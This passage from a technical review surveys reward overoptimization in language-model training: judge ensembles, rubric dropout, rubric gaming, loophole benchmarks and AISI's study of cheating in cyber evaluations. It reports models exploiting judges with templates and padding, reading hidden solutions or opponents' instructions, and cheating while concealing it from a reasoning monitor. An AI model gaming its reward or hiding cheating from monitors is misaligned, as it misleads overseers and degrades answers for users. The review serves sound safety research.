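$$\max_\pi\; -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \quad\text{subject to}\quad v_i^\pi \ge \theta_i \quad (\text{or } v_i^\pi = \theta_i).$$

Once the scores reach their thresholds, training stops rewarding the policy for raising them and instead pushes it back towards the starting model. This addresses postponement more directly than an ensemble, which keeps rewarding higher scores for as long as training lasts. Moskovitz and colleagues report that their constrained methods improved evaluation results.

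The weakness is that finding the thresholds requires measuring the true objective and, with the first method, continuing training runs past the peak. This is easy when the true objective is an average of automatic scores on short dialogues, but expensive when measuring it requires many human ratings. Training past the peak could also be dangerous if it did damage outside the experiment.

### Panels of language models

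Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used general language models as judges. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They showed a judge each solution, asked "Is the answer correct?" and used the judge's log probability of "Yes" as the reward. At first the model being trained served as its own judge, and its accuracy still rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to that of a model trained on the true answers.

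The researchers then trained far beyond the point where accuracy leveled off. The reward kept rising, but accuracy collapsed. The solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer had to be right, or repeated the final answer over and over. Rentschler and Roberts compare this to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever a question suggests.

The next experiment used a panel of four judges from different model families: the policy itself and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward was the average of their four log-probabilities. It was noticeably smoother than the reward from one judge, but accuracy collapsed late in training in both cases.

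The averaging rule makes this result more worrying, because an average of logarithms gives a dissenting judge a lot of influence. If three judges put the probability of "Yes" at 0.9 and the fourth puts it at 0.001, the ordinary average is 0.68, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of 0.16. A template that one judge firmly rejected would have earned little, but the policy found templates that most of the judges endorsed.

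Giving the judge the correct answers to a small share of the problems worked much better than adding three more judges. Rentschler and Roberts put these answers in the judge's instructions, and the policy didn't see which problems they covered. With answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable through the extended training, and with 1% it declined only slightly.

The reward is the logarithm of the judge's confidence, which may help explain why so few known answers were enough. Suppose a trick raises that confidence from 90% to 100% on 99 problems, which adds 10.4 to the total reward. On the hundredth problem, the judge has the right answer and gives the policy's wrong one a 1 in 100,000 chance of being correct. The reward for that problem is −11.5, which outweighs the gain on all the others. But this remedy requires trustworthy answers, and the hardest cases for a multi-proxy defense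 are tasks for which nobody has them.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, looked for a better way to combine language-model judges. They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base, using medical questions with a rubric for each. Each judge read the rubric and gave one overall rating. In their method, called RaRE, a judge's rating counts for more if the judge is confident. A language model assigns a probability to every possible rating from 1 to 5, and the judge's weight is

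$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \text{variance of the rating}} .$$

Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a rating of 4, and another splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5. The second judge's average rating is 3 and its variance is 4, so its weight is 0.2. The combined rating is 3.83 instead of the plain average of 3.5.

RaRE also drops disputed answers. In the medical runs, if the two judges' ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale, the answer received the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. The training method compares answers within such a group, so it neither reinforced nor discouraged the disputed one. The policies then took HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, on which the untrained model scored 0.257:

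| Judges | How the ratings were combined | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | One judge | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | One judge | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | One judge | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average, disputed answers dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | Plain average, disputed answers dropped | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | Confidence weighting | 0.330 |
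| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | Confidence weighting, disputed answers dropped | 0.364 |

The plain average of Gemini and DeepSeek did worse than DeepSeek alone. For DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, confidence weighting and dropping disputed answers each scored below the single judges when used separately, but using both gave the best score. The full method also ranked first when a second evaluator, from another model family, graded the same answers. Some lower rankings changed under that evaluator, and DeepSeek alone then beat Gemini and DeepSeek combined with disputed answers dropped. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the method scored 0.412 against 0.406 for the best single judge, a difference that was not statistically significant over five training runs.

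The gain also depended heavily on the threshold for a dispute. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, Gemini and DeepSeek scored 0.314 without dropping anything. Thresholds of 25%, 30% and 35% gave 0.301, 0.330 and 0.273. Such similar thresholds have no obvious reason to differ this much in effect, and some of the difference may be chance. The uncertainty ranges for HealthBench come from resampling the prompts, so they don't account for variation between training runs.

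Disagreement between the judges also didn't usually mean that a trick had fooled one of them. In later runs with GPT-4o mini and a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of the dropped answers because it was the more lenient judge.

Liu and colleagues trained for only 100 steps, with 6,400 sampled answers in all, which is too short to test for a late collapse. Some signs of hacking had already appeared, though. When gpt-oss-120b was the only judge, 97% of the policy's answers on the 1,000-prompt subset reached the 4,000-character limit, up from 4% before training. The experiment shows that two judges can provide a better training signal than one, but not how long the advantage lasts.

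### Hiding part of the rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models for much longer. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which answered medical and science questions. GPT-4o mini judged each answer against a rubric, and the rubrics averaged nearly 30 criteria. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gold judge, graded answers to questions from separate benchmarks. The main runs lasted 600 steps, or about 1.3 passes through the data. For the science questions, that comes to roughly 600,000 sampled answers, nearly a hundred times as many as in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

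The many criteria did not prevent overoptimization. On the medical benchmark, the largest policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers rose to 72%. The decline was steeper in science, where the gold score fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. By then the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. These satisfied criteria such as "well-organized", which appear in many rubrics, so the same trick could earn reward on many prompts.

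Yang and colleagues therefore hid a random part of each rubric at every step. All answers to the same prompt faced the same remaining criteria, so their scores stayed comparable. The gold scores of the largest policy, in percent, were as follows:

| Criteria hidden | Medical, peak | Medical, average of steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, average of steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
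| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The peak scores barely differ, and most of the benefit appears after the peak. The science score still fell 18.0 points from its peak with about 30% of the criteria hidden, and 16.4 points with about 50% hidden.

To test whether the method only delays the same collapse, Yang and colleagues extended the 50% runs and the runs with nothing hidden to two full passes through the data. The gap persisted. They also compared the policies at moments when the training judge was wrongly crediting the same share of criteria. If hiding criteria only slowed training, their gold scores at these moments should have been similar. But after the first pass, the medical policy trained with hidden criteria scored higher at every such moment, by 0.2 to 2.5 points, and the science policy did at nearly all of them. The method therefore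 seems to do more than delay the collapse, although each condition was run only once.

Their mathematics explains what the method changes. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $\delta_{k,i}$ be the difference between answer $i$'s result on that criterion and the average result in its group. With the full rubric, the answer's lead over the group is $u_i = \sum_k w_k\delta_{k,i}$. If each criterion disappears independently with probability $f$, the lead on the remaining criteria has

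$$\text{mean } (1-f)\,u_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{variance } f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2 .$$

Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. With $f = 0.5$, both lead by 2 points on average, but the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. Training gets a noisier signal about the first answer, which may slow its progress towards answers like it. But the average leads are all scaled by the same factor, so training still rewards exploits. Yang and colleagues treat this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

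Hiding criteria works less well when several of them reward the same thing. One medical rubric, for example, had three criteria about the age after which a childhood elbow injury becomes rare. If two such criteria are each hidden half the time, independently, both are hidden only a quarter of the time. Hiding similar criteria together raised the late gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Hiding about 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than hiding none, perhaps because the rest no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer.

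Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues repeated only the medical runs of their 4-billion-parameter policy with half the criteria hidden. In the first run, the late gold score averaged 26.2%, 3 points above the policy trained on the full rubric. In the second, it averaged 23.1%, which would have eliminated the gain. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from a single pair of runs.

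### Whether postponement is enough

A defense that only postpones failure can be as good for a developer as one that prevents it, if it lasts until the training run ends. In the science experiment, the policy trained on the full rubric scored 67.5% at its peak, about ten points more than the best policy with hidden criteria averaged in steps 400 to 600. Stopping at the right time therefore helped more than hiding criteria and continuing to train. But hiding criteria reduced the loss from stopping too late. At step 600, the score was about 53% with hidden criteria and 46% without them. The ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues also raised the peak.

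This argument for postponement assumes that someone will notice the peak, which the training reward doesn't show. In the late medical runs, the largest policy earned 98.0% of the available reward with the full rubric and 97.6% with half of it hidden, although its gold score was already declining in both cases. Each group of researchers saw the decline because they had a better measurement. Rentschler and Roberts had the correct answers, and Yang and colleagues had a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much per token. A company training the most capable model has no stronger model to use as a judge, though it can still use tests and human experts where those are reliable.

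There may also be no single right moment to stop training. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that each component of a combined reward can stop being useful at a different level, so optimizing one component may already be doing harm while optimizing another still improves the policy.

Some failures are easy to see without a better judge. Late in the science run with the full rubric, every answer reached the maximum length, and a person who read a few would have noticed the templates. Less obvious exploits lack such visible signs, and an additional check can hide the evidence. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that when a second check was applied to a model's written reasoning under strong optimization pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped saying so openly.

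A developer without a trustworthy measurement can still stop training at a point that worked in earlier runs, but this is safe only if the new policy doesn't find exploits any sooner than the old one did. Later work offers other stopping methods.

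## Whether the checks can cover everything that matters

A falling true score doesn't show whether the judge misapplied the rubric or the rubric left something out. Mahmoud and colleagues designed an experiment that measures the two problems separately.

### Credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They did two runs in each subject, changing only the judge, with GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the majority of a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects. The panel evaluated the results but had no influence on training.

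The reward rises partly because the answers improve and partly because the policy learns what fools the judge. To separate these effects, the researchers looked every 25 steps at the criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the last evaluation. They then calculated

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}} .$$

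If the newly credited criteria are worth 20 points and all three panel members reject criteria worth 8 of those points, the rate is 40%. A criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel member accepts it, so Mahmoud and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds.

| Subject | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

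By the end of the medical run, about two-thirds of the new credit the weak judge gave the policy was undeserved. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

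The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. In 36%, the judge credited an answer that met only part of the requirement, such as giving one of two facts. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied, and in 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but both made the three kinds in nearly the same proportions. This makes it less likely that adding a second judge of the same type would cancel these mistakes.

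Some of the strong judge's apparent mistakes may actually be mistakes by the panel. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical experts, the strong judge scored 80.2 on a measure of agreement that gives passes and fails equal weight, and the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. The panel is therefore useful as a second opinion, but it isn't clearly a better judge.

The paper also proposes a way to decide when to stop training without consulting a panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the researchers measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric:

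$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl[\ell(o_n \mid x_n) - \ell(o_n \mid x_n, C_n)\bigr].$$

$o_n$ is an answer to prompt $x_n$ written with access to rubric $C_n$, and $\ell$ is the answer's average log-probability per token. The difference is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write as if it had the rubric. In all four runs, the difference peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. The difference can therefore warn of a weak judge, and it takes little compute. But it measures progress towards meeting the rubric's criteria, so it can't detect that the criteria are wrong. With the strong judge, it kept improving until the end of training.

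### Answers that meet more criteria and are worse

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the three panel models to compare the final medical policy, trained with the strong judge, with the original model on 500 prompts. When the models graded by the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. They also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

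| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Using the strong judge instead of the weak one more than halved the decline in overall quality in both subjects. Even in science, where the decline was smaller, the trained policy won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

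However, the instructions for these comparisons counted against the style that training had produced. The models had to pay special attention to factual errors and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but other instructions might have given the original model a smaller majority.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics mainly reward answers for including things. They had a language model classify the 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts. Criteria that reward including something, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X", carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that penalize faults, such as a ban on made-up eligibility rules, carried 8.6%. The imbalance is understandable, since an expert can list the facts a good answer should contain much more easily than all the ways an answer can mislead.

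During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for criteria about faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. For a given prompt, answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more claims and more false claims, but not a higher proportion of false ones. On this evidence, these answers had more errors because they made more claims.

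This resembles the earlier resource example, in which a system neglects whatever its designers left off the list. But the rubrics did give about 3.6% of their weight to criteria that require the judge to verify correctness, and the policy met slightly more of these after training, 39.1% against 36.2%. That is hard to reconcile with the drop in factual correctness that the panel reported when judging without the rubric, unless most of the errors were in material that these criteria didn't cover.

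The explanation also rests on correlations. Nobody in this study rebalanced the rubrics and retrained the policy to see whether the decline disappeared, and each configuration had only one training run. HealthBench provides a partial comparison, because physicians wrote its rubrics and 22.5% of their weight penalizes faults. On HealthBench prompts, the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. But the policy had trained on the other rubrics, and the models that rated it didn't see HealthBench's, so the smaller decline isn't evidence that more balanced rubrics would have trained a better policy.

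### Whether the list or the sum is at fault

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) confirms the reversal but attributes it to the weighted sum, in which easy extras can offset a failure on the one decision that matters. Before any training, the researchers tested this by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, no more than a harmless paraphrase did.

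Their alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a medical consultation, such as ruling out emergencies. A group earns credit only if the answer meets every criterion in it. With $q_i = 1$ if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i\in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k},$$

where $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$ and $\tilde w_k$ is their total weight. Take a group of three equal criteria, where the policy meets each of the other two 30% of the time, independently. Under a weighted sum, meeting the third criterion always earns a third of the group's weight. Under ProRubric it earns the whole weight, but only when the answer also meets the other two, which happens 9% of the time. An isolated extra is worth much less, and the last missing piece is worth much more.

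Each group also has a failure clause. An answer that makes the error described there, such as delaying urgent care, gets no credit for that group, whatever else the answer contains.

To detect harm that the training rubrics miss, the researchers scored the policies on criteria that physicians had written for HealthBench and that played no part in training. These ask, for instance, whether an emergency referral is stated clearly or buried in text. The table gives this score as "appropriateness" for Qwen3-4B, next to the score on HealthBench's ordinary rubrics:

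| Training reward | Rubric score | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the weighted sum caused part of the loss. Asking the judge for one overall score, the looser method that *Rubrics as Rewards* describes, worked as well as ProRubric in medicine. In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, while the two simpler changes each recovered at most 3.2. In writing, appropriateness rose by 16 points even with the weighted sum.

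The results don't rule out the list of criteria as a source of the problem, though. Most of the loss in medicine remained under every method. When the researchers added a needless high-risk test to an answer, the weighted sum hardly changed, because no criterion forbade it. Under ProRubric the reward fell by 5.8 points, largely because of the failure clauses, which add requirements that the original list lacked. The sum determines how much an omission affects the reward, but regrouping criteria can't penalize a fault that none of them mentions.

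ProRubric still adds up its groups' scores, so extra material can raise the total. Its policy's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. Two language models judged the answers without a rubric and differed on whether ProRubric's policy was better than the untrained one. This evaluation can reveal an omission if the physicians thought of it or the judges detect it unprompted.

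### Finding the gaps before training, or during it

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find omissions in a rubric before training begins. One language model writes a bad answer that satisfies every criterion. In the paper's example, a rubric checks only that the answer names Paris as the capital of France, and the model's answer adds that Paris is in Asia. If a second model confirms that the defect is serious, a third revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer approves the new criteria. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change.

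The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, versus 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. The number of criteria barely grew. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers. The researchers also trained three small policies on the rubrics and evaluated them on general benchmarks, where RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons.

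The answer pairs can reveal an omission in the rubric when the worse answer contains the fault that the rubric omits. But nobody had optimized those answers against the rubric. The benchmarks test optimized policies, using a judge that isn't limited to the rubric. RubricArmor kept its lead there when the scoring adjusted for length and style. The paper calls this "indirect evidence" against reward hacking, but doesn't report whether reward and answer quality diverged during longer training.

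RubricArmor automates the patching from the story about the AI and heroin, and makes the patches before the policy can do any harm. Its attacks become rarer over the rounds, which the researchers take as a sign of convergence, but the attacker may equally have reached the limit of what it can find. A policy that is better at finding loopholes than the attacker could still find more, and a defect that the confirming model doesn't recognize is never repaired.

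In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) mainly study misapplied criteria. They had GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 answers that had earned credit, deleting everything that met a particular criterion and leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for that criterion in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Both judges often rewarded answers for sounding as if they met the criterion.

In their method, the judge gives three scores on each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. Between stages of training, the system also rewrites vague criteria based on the policy's answers. "Considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". A revision must keep the original meaning, so this step can't add a requirement that the designers forgot. Two further scores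 offer some protection against such omissions because they cover the whole answer. One caps the reward if the answer makes unsupported claims, and the other reduces it if the answer is padded, incoherent or off topic.

On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers, MetaRubric scored 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than standard training with a fixed rubric. Much of that gain didn't require a better rubric. Against the best alternative training algorithm for each model, MetaRubric led by 0.2 to 1.8 points, with one training run per result. PubMedQA's answers don't depend on the rubric, so the benchmark can reveal a rubric omission that leads to wrong conclusions, but not one that makes an answer tedious or badly organized. Fan and Yoon report only accuracy on HealthBench-Hard, so those results have a similar limit.

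A new policy trained on MetaRubric's finished rubric, with no further updates to the rubric, scored 9.04 on HealthBench-Hard. That is barely above the untrained model's 8.83, while the full method reached 13.02. In this experiment at least, most of the benefit came from scoring and revising as the policy changed, so a designer couldn't have obtained it by writing the final rubric at the start.

### When the designers know that something is missing

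Designers who can't complete the list may still know roughly what it lacks. Stuart Armstrong argues that an AI can handle this uncertainty by ordinary averaging. His example in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* has 1,005 variables and a budget of 1,000 units. The AI knows that people care about five specific variables and 100 of the others, but not which 100. Spending $x$ units on a variable raises it to $\sqrt{x}$.

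An AI that maximizes only the five known variables spends 200 units on each and nothing on the rest. If it maximizes the expected average of everything people care about, each uncertain variable counts for a tenth as much as a known one, so the AI spends about 67 units on each known variable and two-thirds of a unit on each uncertain one. If people would consider the world only as good as its worst important variable, the AI spends about one unit on each variable. The AI becomes cautious because it accounts for both what it doesn't know and how much neglect would matter.

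A more direct way to be cautious is to list candidate value functions $U_1, \dots, U_n$ and maximize the lowest score, as the minimum rule does for judges. Armstrong compares this with a weighted average:

$$\max_\pi \min_i U_i(\pi) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\pi \sum_i p_i\,U_i(\pi),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that $U_i$ is the true one. The minimum offers a guarantee, because the true value of a plan can't be lower than its lowest score. But the guarantee holds only if the true value function is on the list. Designers therefore need a reason to believe that it is, and Armstrong argues that with such a reason they could build a weighted average that works as well or better.

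Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely candidates. Plan A scores 10 on all but one of them and 0 on the last, while plan B scores 1 on all of them. Choosing by the minimum score gives B, which sacrifices a large gain to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of a zero. Choosing by the average gives A, 9.99 to 1. If the zero stands for a catastrophe, the designers can enter it as −1,000,000. Plan A's average then falls to about −990, and choosing by the average gives B too. Using the average can be as cautious as using the minimum when the risk justifies it, but it requires the designers to say how bad each outcome would be.

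Maximizing the minimum can also produce absurd results. If one candidate's score is terrible under every plan, the system will sacrifice almost everything else for a tiny chance of improving that score. Armstrong concedes that, in practice, people may make more mistakes when they try to specify all the trade-offs than when they use a crude rule such as the minimum.

Abram Demski had earlier made a similar claim for averaging, but withdrew it in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He now thinks averaging doesn't fully solve even the mildest form of the problem, where selecting on a noisy score partly selects for the noise. One difficulty is that a true value function with a low probability may have no influence on the outcome. Suppose every candidate value function scores plans from 0 to 1, and the true one has probability $p$. A plan that is perfect by the true values averages at least $p$,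 but one that is worthless by those values can average up to $1-p$. The designers can be sure that the perfect plan wins only if $p$ is above one half. Armstrong's side replies that this worst case assumes values that are roughly linear in resources. They argue that if neglecting something important causes steep losses, even a small probability that it matters gives the AI a reason to protect it.

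Good probabilities are also hard to obtain. The *AISC team report*, from a group at the research program AI Safety Camp, notes that the best-looking actions usually lie far from the cases where designers have data about true value. The AI then has to rely on its prior assumptions about how trustworthy the proxy is, which are notoriously hard to specify. The exact calculation may be too large to carry out. A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* adds that designers don't have to choose between an average and a minimum. They could, for example, use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal to let representatives of each candidate value bargain in an imaginary parliament.

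None of these rules helps with a value that isn't on the list. Armstrong accepts this, and his example starts with all 1,005 variables already named. He suggests that an AI might extend the list by studying people and working out what else could matter to them, but he doesn't say how to tell when the list is complete. A reader also asked how the method would cope with other agents that notice what the system puts resources into and divert those resources to themselves, and the answer was "It doesn't, not really."

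## Whether more capable systems game their checks more

Most of the experiments so far compared different checks on policies of similar ability, but the critics' prediction is about what happens when the checks stay the same and the policy gets stronger. Two studies from 2022 tested this and got different results.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. Both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy began to overoptimize at about the same point as the smaller one. The gap between proxy score and gold score was also nearly the same for both. The larger policy gained less from the training, probably because its answers were better to begin with. Mahmoud and colleagues later found that policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited a weak judge to about the same extent.

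Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found that stronger agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. They tested nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: highway traffic, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. They varied the agents' optimization power, for example by enlarging their networks. With five of the nine proxies, including the one that led a car to park on the on-ramp, the true reward fell as the agents improved, and in four of those cases it fell abruptly.

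A small gain in proxy reward can cause such a drop. Suppose merging earns a proxy reward that rises from 6 to 9 with skill, while parking earns 10 but only a large network can learn it. The true reward then improves with network size until the policy can park, and then collapses. Designers who had tested only the smaller policies would have expected further improvement.

The two studies differ partly because of what a larger policy could do in each. In Gao and colleagues' study, both policies answered the same kind of prompt, and the larger one had no new type of action available. It searched much the same pool of answers, so the judge's errors were about equally easy to reach. In Pan and colleagues' highway task, the strategy with the highest proxy reward was unlike anything the smaller policies did. Gao and colleagues also compared policies that had moved equally far from their starting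 models, whereas Pan and colleagues compared agents at the end of training. If a stronger policy moves further in the same number of steps, any extra gaming that results will show up only in Pan and colleagues' comparison.

An optimizer can surpass its designers by searching more, understanding the checks better, or taking actions the designers didn't foresee. Gao and colleagues tested wider search among familiar actions, and Pan and colleagues tested wider search that sometimes reached unforeseen actions. Neither study tested a policy that understands its checks.

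### Loopholes planted on purpose

Counting hacks by current language models is difficult because somebody has to read what each model did and decide whether it was cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by planting the loopholes deliberately. It used text versions of games such as Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship and gave the model access to mock files. In single-player games, the files contained the solution or revealed a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, the files let the model read its opponent's private instructions or interfere with what the opponent saw. A program then recorded every use of a loophole.

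Each loophole $h$ in the planted set $\mathcal H$ is a function that equals 1 when action $a_t$, taken after observation $o_t$, exploits it. The hack rate is the share of runs in which this happens at least once:

$$p_{\text{hack}} = \Pr\bigl[\,h(o_t,a_t)=1 \text{ for some step } t \text{ and some } h\in\mathcal H\,\bigr].$$

Twelve models played 21 games, with five runs of each game and three rounds per run. The table orders them by how many rounds they won without hacking, which is a rough measure of ability:

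| Model | Rounds won without hacking | Average hack rate | Lowest and highest rate across the four kinds of loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.3% | 9.5% | 0% to 36% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.9% | 25.9% | 5.7% to 60% |
| o3 | 56.0% | 16.0% | 0% to 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.8% | 20.2% | 7.2% to 34.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.3% | 19.0% | 1.8% to 40% |
| GPT-5-Codex | 52.6% | 23.3% | 2.9% to 40% |
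| GPT-5.4 | 52.3% | 8.5% | 0% to 28% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 51.5% | 22.7% | 0% to 50% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.7% | 28.5% | 0% to 56.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 48.4% | 10.0% | 0% to 40% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.3% | 13.8% | 0% to 44% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39.6% | 9.0% | 0% to 36% |

The better players did not clearly hack more. The two middle columns have a correlation of 0.33, which falls to 0.08 without Gemma, the weakest player. The measure of ability also leaves out the rounds in which a model hacked. If those rounds tended to be harder, the measure overstates how skilled frequent hackers are.

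The last column shows why one test is not enough to call a model honest or dishonest. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution, but it exploited a bug in 28% of the runs that contained one. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs but interfered with the opponent in only 5.7%.

Roth and colleagues also tested five of the models while varying the difficulty of the game and the difficulty of the hack separately. Most models hacked more when they had fewer guesses in Wordle or more disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Models hacked less when the Wordle solution was hidden more thoroughly. Qwen and Kimi hacked in every run when the solution was easiest to find, but never at any harder level.

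Both effects fit the cost argument, in which a system exploits a loophole only if $p\,G - C > B$. A harder game lowers $B$, the expected payoff from playing properly, and a better-hidden solution raises the cost $C$. Capability affects both sides of the inequality, because a more capable model is better at both playing the game and finding loopholes. On a fixed set of tasks these effects may roughly cancel, which could explain why the table shows no trend.

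Greater capability makes a model better at both honest work and exploiting loopholes, but these effects won't cancel if developers give better models harder work. Suppose a success by either route earns one point and trying a loophole carries no penalty. A weak model succeeds honestly 40% of the time and could exploit the loophole 30% of the time, while a stronger model's rates are 90% and 80%. Honest work earns more points on average for both models. The developers then move the stronger model to tasks that it completes honestly only 40% of the time. If the loopholes are no better hidden than before, cheating now earns twice as many points on average as honest work. Checks that were adequate for the old tasks can therefore fail on the new ones, even though neither the checks nor the model has changed.

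Telling the models not to hack lowered the hacking rate for all five but didn't bring it to zero. Threatening them with replacement made little difference, and Claude and Gemini hacked less under pressure. In runs of ten consecutive Wordle games, a model that had hacked once almost always did so again.

Some of the recorded hacks may have been innocent. The standard instructions didn't forbid opening other files, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might open one out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident. The experiment tests whether models search widely enough to find and use loopholes that the designers already know about. It can't measure actions the designers didn't foresee, because the program only detects the use of planted loopholes.

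### How often models cheat and how much it matters

Tests whose loopholes are less artificial also show large differences between models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models multi-step tasks with occasional shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took a shortcut, while a DeepSeek-R1 model took one 13.9% of the time.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, where a model must find a hidden string of characters without going outside a defined scope. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model in the analysis sometimes attempted to cheat, and more capable models did not attempt it more often. The institute concludes that training methods, including alignment training, substantially shape this behavior. An automated monitor counted the attempts and may have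 missed some. Asking the models instead would not have worked well, because they called their own cheating wrong less than half the time.

A more capable model can do more harm than its predecessor even if it cheats no more often. If it cheats half as often but does ten times the damage each time, the expected damage is five times as large. Rogero (2026) concludes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute review, that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways. AISI likewise expects that they may find methods that are harder to detect.

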